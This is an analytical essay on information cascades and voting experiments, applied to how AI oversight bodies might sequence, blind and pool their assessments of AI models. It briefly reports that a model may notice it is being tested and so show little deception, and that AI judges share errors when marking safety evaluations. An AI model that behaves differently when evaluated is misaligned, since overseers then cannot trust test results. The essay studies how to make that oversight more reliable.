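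In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that this test can find a bias where there is none. The first student in a sequence, for instance, has only her own ball to go by and should always follow it. But if an experiment has few rounds, the balls may by chance point to the wrong urn more than half the time. Weizsäcker's count would then treat following her ball as an error. Four experimental treatments in the data produce this kind of misleading estimate.

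To see how much this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated how players with correct expectations would behave if they sometimes made mistakes, but fewer when more money was at stake. By construction, such players are as likely to contradict their evidence as to follow it when it has a 50% chance of being wrong. Measured by Weizsäcker's method, that point appeared to be 56% for players who made few mistakes and 66% for those who made many. The second figure is close to the 68% that Weizsäcker had found for real people.

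Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated his analysis using the true contents of the urns instead of estimates from the draws. Their data set had 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants and overlapped with his by about 95%.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her own evidence is wrong at which the average person gives it up | 68% | 61% |
| The same chance as odds | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
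| Best choice made, where following others pays | 44% | 60% |

The bias is smaller but persists. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues still reject the hypothesis that people have correct expectations. People followed their own evidence 92% of the time when it was the better guide, far more often than they followed others when others were the better guide. They also remained less likely to choose well when earlier guesses contradicted their evidence, even when the stakes were the same.

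The loss of money shrank much more. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that people earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own evidence. These figures are not directly comparable with Weizsäcker's 53%, which is apparently a share of all the prizes on offer, since a random guess wins half the time. Even perfect choices would not win every prize. If following others is right 65% of the time, someone who tosses a coin still earns 77% of what the best choices would.

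Weizsäcker's web appendix partly checks the objection, because chance should matter less in situations that came up often. For situations that occurred more than ten times, the straight lines fitted there imply that the average person gives up her own evidence once the chance that it is wrong reaches 69% to 75%, depending on the statistical method. For situations that occurred more than 100 times, the threshold is about 66% with either method, which still suggests a clear bias. But Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention a large experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which people showed almost no tendency to favour their own evidence. The bias seems real on average, but its size varies too much between experiments for one number to describe it.

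People gave up their own evidence most readily after a run of identical guesses. Weizsäcker's appendix shows that early participants in such runs mostly followed their own evidence, while later ones learned fairly quickly from the others. He concluded that people do better when the earlier choices are unambiguous. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the money at stake, since following a long unanimous run pays more.

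### When people follow too much

In most of these experiments everyone had equally good evidence, so the only mistake people could make late in a cascade was to follow earlier choices too little. The earlier theory also predicts that a body with much better tests will break a run of wrong verdicts. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) tested whether people with strong evidence do this.

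Seven participants publicly guessed in turn which of two states was the true one, each with private evidence that was right two-thirds of the time. Eight others saw these guesses and made their own in private, with evidence that was right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. A run of identical public guesses, however long, reflected at most two pieces of private evidence, which together give odds of about 4 to 1. One piece of the strongest evidence gives odds of 6 to 1, so a participant who held it should never have followed the others against it.

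The average participant with the strongest evidence followed the majority once the public guesses against her outnumbered those in her favour by at least four. This hurt these participants' results so much that they would have done better without seeing anyone's guesses. Participants with the weakest evidence made the opposite mistake. When they saw a single contrary guess, they kept to their own evidence almost half the time, although the incentive to follow the other person was 1.75 times as strong. Among participants who guessed privately, about a third learned well from others, a third conformed too much and a third relied too much on their own evidence.

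An oversight body with unusually good tests could make the same mistake. If four weaker bodies had already cleared an AI model one after another, it might clear the model too, despite an alarming result that deserved more weight than all four verdicts.

March and Ziegelmeyer ran three further experiments to find out why people sometimes conform too much and sometimes rely too much on their own evidence. Participants saw the evidence itself in one experiment, guesses by computers that they knew followed Bayes' rule in another, and guesses by other people in the third. When participants saw the evidence, 14% conformed too much and 32% relied too much on their own evidence. These shares were 44% and 16% when they saw the computers' guesses, and 34% and 49% when they saw other people's. People seem to discount others' guesses largely because they doubt that the others reason well. When they had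 no such doubts, they copied too much because they treated each guess as if it reflected the guesser's own evidence.

Far fewer people conformed too much when they saw the evidence, which supports publishing test results along with verdicts. But seeing the evidence did not fully solve the problem. The average participant with the strongest evidence still abandoned it when the incentive to keep to it was 1.4 times as strong as the incentive to give it up. The experiment with the computers also suggests that a highly respected institute may be more dangerous to follow than one that others partly distrust.

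Two other experiments that March and Ziegelmeyer discuss show the same weakness. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) showed participants the choices of a whole group from the previous period. Because those choices repeated older evidence, careful reasoning sometimes required going against them. Participants mostly counted the repeated evidence again and imitated too much. Brunner and Goeree (2011) tested Callander and Hörner's prediction that a latecomer should sometimes side with the minority. Their participants tended to follow the majority, but they lost little by doing so because the other participants did not behave as the theory assumed either.

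Cascades of refusals occurred even when refusals were hidden, although the earlier model of hidden refusals rules them out. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck had people decide in turn whether to invest. Each participant knew how many predecessors had invested, but not how many had declined or how many had come before her. Participants in these cascades declined whatever their own evidence indicated. A government that sees few clearances of an AI model might likewise restrict the model without having learned anything bad about it.

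### What the reward does

An oversight body may care about more than whether its own verdict is right. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) had people judge in random order, with the same kind of private evidence as before, and changed only what they paid participants for.

- When they paid each person for a correct guess, they replicated the cascades of Anderson and Holt.
- When they paid people according to whether the majority of guesses was right, cascades became much rarer.
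- When they paid people more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, cascades were substantial.

The example of five bodies with 70% accuracy helps explain the second result. Suppose A and B have restricted the model, and C's tests are reassuring. If C is judged on its own verdict, it should restrict, which is right 70% of the time. If only the majority's verdict matters, restricting creates a majority of three, so the joint verdict is also right 70% of the time. If C instead clears the model, its own verdict is right only 30% of the time, but the joint verdict is right 78.4% of the time, provided D and E also follow their own tests. This is because D and E can still overturn the first two verdicts if both get reassuring results, in which case A and B were probably wrong.

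Governments could therefore reduce cascades without hiding any verdicts if each body cared more about the joint verdict than about its own record. This is harder to arrange than in a laboratory because each institute answers to its own minister, who can blame it for clearing a dangerous model even if its dissent was useful to the others. An institute that depends on an ally for access to models may also feel pressure to agree with that ally, which resembles the third scheme more than the second.

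### Voting one after another

When committee members vote in turn, later members can use what earlier votes reveal. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms*, describe earlier experiments by Morton and Williams in which later voters sometimes used this information and made better-informed choices than people who voted simultaneously. Participants in these experiments could not abstain.

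Battaglini and colleagues allowed abstention and made voting costly. Otherwise they used the earlier model with a majority vote, in which everyone wants the joint decision to be right. When a committee of three votes in sequence, the third member can abstain and save the cost of voting if the first two agree. When the members vote simultaneously, none knows whether her vote will matter, so some pay to cast an unnecessary vote and others abstain when their vote is needed.

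Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey compared sequential and simultaneous voting in the laboratory at different voting costs. Sequential voting combined the members' information better, but it was unfair because early voters paid the voting cost more often while later ones benefited. In 2005 the researchers reported that sequential voting also produced more efficient outcomes on average, but in the published version (2007) they limited this advantage to some information environments. Under both procedures, participants departed significantly from the strategies the theory predicts.

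The result supports sequential verdicts by oversight bodies less than it seems to, because the costs arise at different stages. Participants in the experiment received evidence for free and paid to vote, whereas an oversight body pays a lot for testing and almost nothing to announce a verdict. Late voters who abstained had already seen their evidence, which their committee did not need, but a late institute that stayed out would never produce its evidence. The unfairness would still apply, since the bodies that test first pay for work that benefits the others.

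Knowing what others favour can also make a group's decisions worse. MS2Discovery's abstract *The Dark Side of the Vote* reports a voting experiment in which information about the popularity of the options helped when a minority of voters was biased and did harm when a majority was. If most oversight bodies share a blind spot, for instance because they use similar tests, telling each what the others concluded would reinforce it.

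### Professionals and field evidence

Almost all these participants were students or other volunteers. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, ran the urn experiment with both students and professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, and collected more than 1,500 decisions. The traders were better than the students at judging how much an earlier guess was worth, but they too sometimes followed mistaken guesses. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that investors follow others' mistaken choices instead of their own information. Experience seems to improve people's judgement of when to follow others, and an institute's staff may well have this advantage over students too.

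Evidence from ordinary life is closer to what oversight bodies do, but harder to interpret. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites field experiments on hiring by Oberholzer-Gee (2008) and by Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013). Employers were less interested in applicants who had been out of work for longer, apparently because they took the gap as a sign that other firms had turned the applicant down, though no firm had announced a rejection. The survey also cites data on kidney transplants, where patients refused good organs because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. It also reports that John Kerry's early victories over Howard Dean in the 2004 American presidential primaries, where states vote in turn, brought him votes in later states.

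The effect of early results on election day is less clear. Television networks in the United States have often announced projected winners while people in western states were still voting. Battaglini and colleagues discuss a review by Kathleen Frankovic for the network CBS, which found little evidence of any effect. They point out that the studies she reviewed relied on people's faulty memories in surveys, or on past results from which researchers had to guess how people would otherwise have voted. Some field studies that do find imitation face a related difficulty, because a later decision-maker may know things about the applicant or candidate that the researcher does not. Laboratory experiments avoid this because the experimenter controls what information each person has.

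### From students to institutes

At the 70% accuracy used in most of the examples, the usual human bias would not delay a cascade among oversight bodies. Suppose each body is right with probability p, A and B have restricted an AI model, and C's tests are reassuring. C's result is then wrong with probability p. Weizsäcker's average participant would ignore it only if p were above about 68%, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' average participant only if p were above 61%. At 70%, C would follow A and B by either estimate, and the cascade would start with the third body, as the theory predicts.

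The bias towards one's own evidence does help when tests are less accurate. At p = 0.6, the average participant in C's position would keep to her own evidence, so a cascade would start only when one verdict led by three rather than two. If later bodies knew this, a long sequence would settle on the right verdict 77% of the time instead of 69%. With five bodies, the majority would be right 68.3% of the time, exactly as often as with simultaneous verdicts, because a lead of three already decides the majority.

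Institutes differ from the students in ways that could strengthen or weaken this protection. An institute that has spent weeks testing a model should be more stubborn than a student with no stake in the ball they drew, because its staff will defend the tests they designed and its mandate is to reach its own conclusion. Its reputation could work either way, since it suffers if it misses a danger that others found but also if it alone restricts a model that turns out to be safe. The students also guessed repeatedly and usually learned the truth within minutes, so they could discover how far to trust the others, whereas an institute may never learn whether a model it cleared was dangerous.

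The experimenters also told participants how accurate everyone's evidence was. No oversight body knows this about its own evidence or another body's. March and Ziegelmeyer's participants changed their behaviour considerably when they had reason to trust the other guessers more. An institute might therefore overrule one ally's verdict too readily and copy another's too readily, depending on its opinion of their staff.

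## Blind parallel assessment, premise by premise

Blind parallel assessment aims to keep each body from hearing its allies' verdicts until it has finished its own work, so that it can neither copy them too readily nor discount them too much. The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer gives every body the same version of the model, with the same access, for the same period.
2. During that period no body learns another's results, either directly or through a third party.
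3. Each body records its conclusion and its grounds, meaning the tests it ran, what they showed and how strongly they point to danger or safety.
4. A coordinator who does no testing holds the records and opens none of them until all have arrived.
5. The bodies, or the coordinator, then pool the records into a joint assessment.

The argument for the procedure rests on three premises:

1. A body cannot follow a verdict that it has not seen.
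2. A body that follows nobody records a conclusion that reflects its own evidence.
3. If every record reflects its author's own evidence, pooling the records combines all the evidence.

If all three premises hold, no cascade can suppress a test result. They hold for the five equal bodies in the earlier examples, whose majority is right 83.7% of the time with simultaneous verdicts. Real institutes deal with the same developers, read the same documents and use similar tools, and each of these can undermine one of the premises.

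### Leaks

A body can learn about another's verdict without reading it, from anything the verdict influences. The developer is the most likely channel, since it deals with every tester. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing and what becomes public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention that OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. From that assurance, METR could infer roughly what OpenAI had found. If a developer made a similar remark to a British team about an American result, the British assessment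 would no longer be blind.

Changes to the model can also reveal one body's findings to the others. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change considerably in the weeks before release. If one body reports a weakness and the developer sends everyone a corrected version, the other bodies can guess that someone found a problem. If the developer withholds the correction until the end, the other bodies finish assessing an outdated model.

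Staff of different institutes know each other, and officials talk to journalists, so a test result could become public, as the White House's request about the order of testing did. Release dates are even harder to hide. A developer that suddenly postpones a launch has probably received bad news from an assessor, and one that launches on schedule probably hasn't.

Even an unreliable leak can change a body's verdict. Suppose a body starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, restricts models above 20%, and makes assessments that are right 70% of the time. It hears a rumour that another such body has cleared the model, and such rumours are right about the verdict 60% of the time. The rumour alone lowers the probability of danger only to 8.6%. But if the body's own assessment is alarming, the probability rises to 18.1% instead of 20.6%, so the body clears a model it would otherwise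 have restricted. The rumour changes the verdict only when an alarming result would otherwise put the body slightly above its threshold.

Recording the grounds limits this damage. The rumour changes the body's verdict, but the alarming test result stays in the record, where the coordinator can use it. Recording the grounds does not help when the testing itself changes, for example when a team that has heard reassuring news searches less hard for an attack.

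*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies in other industries keep confidential information apart during mergers. They analyse sensitive data in isolated "clean rooms", and use "clean teams" whose members see the data but take no part in decisions that it could bias. The paper also calls for secure test environments that stop a developer from observing the tests, which would close the most important channel. The UK institute and Anthropic have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have hardly explored how to protect the testers' results and the developer's secrets at the same time.

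The trend in 2026 has been towards closer contact between AI companies and outside evaluators. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with privileges similar to those of employees. An embedded evaluator sees more of the model, but also works next to people who know what other testers have found.

### Whose evidence a record contains

Even if a body doesn't follow others, its conclusion may reveal little about its own evidence. When the starting probability of danger is too far from the threshold for any test result to change the verdict, recording the grounds for the verdict solves this problem because the coordinator can read the results directly.

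Blind parallel assessment does not help if the body ran no tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the three joint tests that an international network of ten AI safety institutes published, covering work between November 2024 and July 2025. In each, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In a multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform, and Kenya's institute marked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. The documents do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, but Australia ran independent tests in two.

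The network meant these exercises to share capacity, not to collect independent verdicts. A government that counted ten participants as ten sources of evidence would overestimate how much it knew. If Singapore's set-up had failed to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, even careful marking in Kenya could not have revealed them.

Pooling also weakens the incentive to test. Suppose five bodies are each right 70% of the time, a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, and the majority decides. A body that decides alone raises its accuracy from 50% to 70% by testing instead of guessing. In the group, its result affects the joint verdict only if the other four split two to two, which happens 26.5% of the time, so testing adds only 5.3 percentage points to the accuracy of the joint verdict. With nine bodies, it adds 2.7 points. A body that cares only about the joint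 verdict and pays for its own tests may therefore test superficially and rely on the others.

The remedy for shirking is to make each body answer for its own record as well as for the joint verdict. Once the coordinator opens the records, everyone can see who spent four weeks on a model and who spent four days. An institute that knows this in advance has an incentive to do its share, provided somebody reads the reasons each body recorded. Bodies may also vote strategically, recording conclusions they do not believe in order to influence the outcome, but this problem depends on how the joint decision is made.

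### Errors that blinding cannot remove

Blind assessment prevents one body's error from spreading to another, but it does not prevent errors that several bodies make for the same reason. Such errors are likely if the bodies use the same test questions, rely on the same developer documents or have the same AI system mark the answers. Automated marking is common because a test can produce far more text than people have time to read.

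Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges share their errors. Nine language models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. The models worked blind, without seeing one another's answers.

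On average, the errors of two judges had a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that the two always err together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For n judges with an average correlation r, it is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, because at this correlation even an infinite number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), whereas independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

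Models from different companies were almost as closely correlated as models from the same company, so two institutes would gain little by using different companies' systems to mark answers. Human readers were about twice as independent as the AI judges by the same measure.

Even highly capable judges tend to err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, could pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time on a general set of examples, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. On a set compiled for AI safety research, they were right only 71% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel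 of frontier models gave more independent evidence and slightly raised the accuracy of the majority vote on both sets, but the three strongest judges alone still did best on the general set.

All these tasks are simpler than deciding whether a model is dangerous, and nobody has measured how closely the errors of oversight bodies are correlated. The bodies' human specialists probably make them more independent than a panel of language models. But two findings suggest that automated marking would cause errors in actual safety tests. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators on the same 2,160 episodes of AI agents' work and found that each tended to err in a consistent direction. If every institute used a marker that tended to be lenient, more testing would not correct the leniency. In the joint exercise on AI agents, according to Adan and colleagues,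 automated marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes with native speakers had the least control over the tools.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a model from reliability engineering to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It divides errors into those with a common cause, which affect everyone at once, and those that occur separately. The same reasoning applies to oversight bodies. Suppose each body misses a danger 30% of the time, and a third of these misses come from a flaw that all of them share. The flaw then makes everyone miss the danger 10% of the time. In the remaining 90% of cases each body misses it separately with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 22.2%. The probability that all five miss it is

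0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁵ = 10.0%

If five bodies each missed 30% of dangers independently, all five would miss the same danger 0.24% of the time. With a shared flaw, the figure is 10.0%, and adding a sixth body with the same flaw leaves it there. Adding one that uses entirely different methods, and also misses 30% of dangers, lowers it to 3.0%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values in their model rather than measuring them, and the values here are illustrative too. They also warn that using separate tools does not guarantee independent errors. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification, failed together far more often than chance would explain, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

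Shared errors also reduce the advantage of blind assessment. Suppose a flawed tool gives all five bodies the same result in 39% of cases, and that result is right 70% of the time. In all other cases, suppose their results are independent, with the usual 70% accuracy. This again produces a correlation of 0.39. The majority of five sealed verdicts is then right 78.4% of the time, no more than the majority of three independent bodies. Sequential verdicts reach 77.3%, so the gap between the procedures narrows from 1.8 points to 1.1.

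The shared flaw has a larger effect on unanimous verdicts. If danger and safety were equally likely at the outset, five independent findings of danger would make danger 98.6% likely. With the shared flaw, they make it only 76% likely, compared with 84.5% for five unanimous sequential verdicts from bodies with independent errors. A flaw that affects either everyone or no one is an extreme case, and unanimous judges in Kohli's experiment were wrong less often than this. Even so, a government that knows only that the bodies worked blind cannot tell how reliable their agreement is.

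The remedy is for bodies to use different testing methods from one another, as the British and American institutes did in 2024. An institute could also have people re-mark a sample of answers, and bodies could check their automated markers against a small set of examples with known correct answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

### From records to a joint verdict

The simplest way to pool is to count verdicts, which works well if the bodies are equally accurate, their results equally strong and their thresholds the same. It can go badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose three bodies assess a model with a 10% prior and a 20% threshold. Two have ordinary reassuring results, each 3/7 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. The third has made the model produce a working attack, which is 50 times as likely with a dangerous model. Counting verdicts clears the model by two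 to one. Combining the evidence gives odds of

1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 50 = 50/49

or a 50.5% probability of danger, far above the threshold.

Each record should therefore include the strength of the body's own results, separate from its overall belief about the model. Otherwise, evidence that all the bodies read may be counted several times. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and all five bodies read a developer's report that points to danger and is right 65% of the time. Each body then runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time. Three tests point to danger and two to safety. Together, the report and the tests make danger 81% likely. But if each body includes the report in its own estimate and the coordinator multiplies the five sets of odds, the report counts five times and danger seems 98% likely. The coordinator can avoid this by combining the five test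 results and counting the report once.

Shared errors have no such simple correction, because the coordinator seldom knows how large they are. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons between two AI systems, each with 100 pairs of answers and ten judges. On one type of task, treating every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of comparisons, while treating each pair as one observation did so in 52%. Discounting the votes prevents overconfidence, but it cannot restore the missing independence. Kohli tried several more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, some of which used the correct answers to set the weights, and the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

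A meeting to discuss the sealed records can undo the benefits of sealing them. If the bodies speak in turn and may change their views as they listen, their verdicts become sequential again. Suppose A and B have alarming results and speak first, while C, D and E have reassuring ones. The sealed verdicts clear the model by three to two, but if the meeting counts only the final statements, C, D and E each defer to the earlier speakers and all five bodies restrict it.

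C would not make this mistake if it had read D's and E's records before the meeting. The coordinator can therefore open all the records at once and give everyone time to read them before anybody speaks. The coordinator can also keep the original conclusions and record any revisions beside them, with reasons, so that nobody mistakes a revision for new evidence.

Discussion can still catch errors that combining the verdicts arithmetically would miss. One body may recognise that another's alarm came from a badly configured test, or that a reassuring result came from a model that had noticed it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation company Apollo was concerned that such awareness might explain the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers may also spot factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues want them to have a structured chance to correct these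 without influencing the conclusions. The safest time for this is after the coordinator has opened the records, because a developer that comments on one body's draft earlier could pass information from it to another body.

### Cost, time and urgent warnings

Blind parallel assessment duplicates work. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit of a frontier AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes from a few weeks to a few months. A deeper audit over several months might cost $1 million or more. Five basic assessments of one model would therefore cost $1.5 million to $3 million. The US centre's annual budget of $10 million would pay for about ten deeper audits.

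Assessing in sequence saves money only if later bodies skip their tests, and then the evidence from those tests is lost. The cost objection to parallel assessment is stronger when bodies repeat each other's tests. Kalkar and colleagues ask for institutions that avoid unnecessary duplication. Running the same test suite again with the same automated marker is duplication of this kind, but a second assessment with different methods is not.

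On balance, limited time favors working in parallel. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Five bodies taking turns within 20 days would get four days each. Suppose a body's accuracy is 60% after four days of testing and 70% after 20. Five bodies working in parallel for 20 days would reach a correct majority 83.7% of the time. Working in turn for four days each, they would do so at most 68.3% of the time, even if every later body sticks to its own result.

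The parallel procedure puts more strain on the developer, which has to support five teams at once and protect its secrets from all of them. It also requires every government to accept simultaneous access, and it does not address the security concern behind the White House's reported request to let American testers finish first.

A more serious objection is that a seal could delay an urgent warning. A body that discovers in its first week that a model can carry out a devastating cyberattack should not wait three weeks for the others, particularly if the developer already uses the model internally. The procedure needs an emergency exception, and governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on how evaluators should disclose results or how anyone should act on them.

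The exception can leak information, because if every body hears about emergencies, hearing of none is reassuring. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of finding a working attack if the model is dangerous and none if it is safe. If four others report no emergency by the end of the period, the probability of danger falls from 10% to 4.4%. An ordinary alarming result from the fifth body's own tests then raises it only to 9.6%, so with a 20% threshold the body clears the model. A warning should therefore go to the developer, the coordinator and whichever authority can act on it. The remaining testers would learn of it only after recording their conclusions, unless the danger required all testing to stop.

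Sealing also prevents bodies from learning from one another what to look for. In the multilingual exercise, models answering in Kiswahili sometimes gave partial instructions for harmful acts despite adding disclaimers. Weapons specialists at another body might want to know this early so they could check whether the partial instructions would help an attacker. Under a strict seal, they would find out only after their access to the model had ended. A second, open round of testing after the records are unsealed would solve this if the developer extended access.

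### Testing in turn and stopping early

If time is plentiful and money is scarce, the cheapest procedure is for a coordinator to ask one body at a time for a sealed result, open each result privately, and stop once the answer is clear enough. No body learns what the others found, so the results remain independent.

With five equally accurate bodies and an even chance of danger, the coordinator can stop as soon as three results agree, since the remaining ones could not change the majority. This gives the same verdicts as testing with all five and needs 3.9 assessments on average. A fourth body can infer from being asked that the first three disagreed, but not which way they leaned. Disagreement is equally likely for dangerous and safe models if the tests are equally accurate for both.

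The coordinator could instead stop requesting assessments once one kind of result leads by two. If the bodies saw each other's verdicts, a cascade would start at the same point, but here the testing ends. If enough bodies are available, this rule is right 84.5% of the time with an average of 3.4 assessments, so it is more accurate than asking five bodies at once and uses fewer assessments on average.

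Blind parallel assessment of each premise also works when the costs of error are unequal. In the earlier example with a 10% prior and a 20% threshold, its average error cost is 0.202, against 0.254 for a long sequence of verdicts and 0.212 for five simultaneous ones. Most of the improvement over the sequence comes from not accepting a single clearance as final.

The drawback is that five assessments in turn, each taking up to 20 business days, could take 100 business days, or about four and a half months. Few developers would hold back a new flagship model for that long. The method suits a minor update to a model that several bodies already know.

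### Partly blind designs

The coordinator could also combine blind and sequential testing by having three bodies test at the same time, stopping if they agree, and otherwise asking two more together. The table compares this with the other procedures, again assuming 70% accuracy, independent errors and an even chance of danger.

| Procedure | Average number of assessments | Longest duration, in testing periods | Joint verdict is right |
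|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies at once | 3 | 1 | 78.4% |
| Five bodies at once | 5 | 1 | 83.7% |
| Three at once, two more if they disagree | 4.3 | 2 | 83.7% |
| In turn, stop when three agree | 3.9 | 5 | 83.7% |
| In turn, stop at a lead of two, at most five | 3.0 | 5 | 81.9% |
| In turn, stop at a lead of two, no maximum | 3.4 | no limit | 84.5% |

The combined design is as accurate as using five bodies at once and saves about $220,000 to $440,000 per model at Brundage and colleagues' prices for a basic audit. It takes two testing periods when the first three bodies disagree, which happens in 63% of cases.

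The last two bodies in this design would not need to be blind, because the joint verdict is right 83.7% of the time either way. Suppose the first three verdicts split two to one, and the last two bodies know this and test one after the other. If the fourth body's result agrees with the majority, the outcome is settled. If it does not, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the fourth body follows its own tests, and so does the fifth. This design is a small version of Banerjee's proposal to separate only the first few deciders. With seven bodies, keeping only the first three blind would lose some accuracy.

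In another design, the bodies seal only a preliminary conclusion. Each body runs quick automated tests for a few days, records what it thinks, and then shares its findings and continues with slower work by specialists. The bodies can then follow up each other's leads and warn each other early, but they gather only the shallowest evidence independently. If the quick tests are right 60% of the time, the majority of five preliminary conclusions is right 68.3% of the time, so most of the useful evidence has yet to come when the blindness ends. To keep a cascade from forming in the second phase, the bodies would have to publish their later results in full, not just revised verdicts. A body that has recorded an early conclusion may also defend it too stubbornly.

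Oversight bodies could avoid duplication altogether by dividing the risks. One institute could assess biological dangers and another cyberattacks, much as auditors in other sectors sometimes split a company's operations. No institute could then follow another's verdict, because no two would judge the same question. But no second body could catch an institute's mistakes either.

Bodies could also share methods but not results. A weak institute would gain a great deal from a strong one's tests, and Ziosi and colleagues note that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can currently carry out rigorous outside evaluations. But sharing methods would also lead to more shared errors. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.39 lowered the accuracy of a five-body majority from 83.7% to 78.4%. Sharing methods would make up for this if it raised each body's own accuracy from 70% to about 75%.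 That depends on how much the bodies have to learn from each other, and a new institute has far more to learn than two established ones. Established institutes could exchange test suites after recording their conclusions, then run each other's tests to find out what their own had missed.

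## Separate decisions and one joint decision

In the cascade model, each body's verdict applies only in its own country. If C restricts an AI model, D can still decide either way. Governments could instead agree to combine the verdicts into one decision on whether a developer may release the model at all. They might let the majority decide, or adopt a blocking rule, under which any one body can prevent the release. A body with one vote among several should reason differently from one that decides alone. In some cases it should vote against its own test results, even without having seen anyone else's verdict.

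### When a vote makes a difference

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the joint decision, given the other votes. A body that cares only about the joint decision can disregard the cases in which its vote is not pivotal, so it should ask how likely danger is in the cases where its vote is pivotal. It can reason this way even if the ballots are sealed, because it needs to know only the voting rule and roughly how the others tend to vote.

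Under majority rule, this reasoning usually does no harm. Suppose again that five bodies are each right 70% of the time, danger and safety are equally likely, and both mistakes are equally bad. C's vote decides the outcome only if the other four split two to two. If those four all follow their tests, their results cancel out, so C should follow its own test.

The same is true if the bodies vote in turn. Suppose A and B have restricted the model, so public belief is 84.5%, or odds of 49 to 9. If C were deciding only for itself, it would restrict the model whatever its tests showed. But its vote changes the outcome only if D and E both clear the model. Their two reassuring results would multiply the odds by 9/49, making them even. C should therefore follow its own tests, as it would in a sealed ballot.

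### Why the order need not matter

The five-body example is a special case of a general result in Dekel and Piccione's *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (2000). Their voters choose between two options, and one option wins if it gets a required number of votes, which can be anywhere from about half of the votes to all of them. The voters are interchangeable at the outset, so nobody has better evidence than anyone else. They may vote all at once, one by one or in groups, and later voters see the earlier votes.

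An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing their strategy alone. Dekel and Piccione consider equilibria of the simultaneous vote in which all voters use their evidence, and use it in the same way. They prove that any such equilibrium is still an equilibrium whatever order people vote in.

The reason is that a pivotal voter knows how many of the others voted each way, whatever the order. Seeing the earlier votes tells her only who voted which way, which doesn't matter when the voters are interchangeable. Late voters know more than early ones, but the extra information would not change their votes when those votes are pivotal. Dekel and Piccione conclude that theory cannot predict when people will vote if they can choose their own timing, because any order can be part of an equilibrium.

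The proof fails if voters have unequal evidence, because it then matters who voted which way. In the earlier example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, a weak body that votes last should side with the strong one if the first two votes are split. The result also may not hold with three options. If governments can choose limited release as well as "clear" and "restrict", a vote can be pivotal in more than one way, and later voters can judge from the earlier votes which is more likely.

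The result is stronger under a blocking rule, where any one body can stop the model, and it does not require interchangeable voters. A vote to clear matters only if every other body also clears the model. A body in a sealed ballot has to assume that the others will, while a body voting in sequence can see that the earlier ones have. Dekel and Piccione prove that essentially all equilibria are the same whatever the order, so sealing the votes makes essentially no difference.

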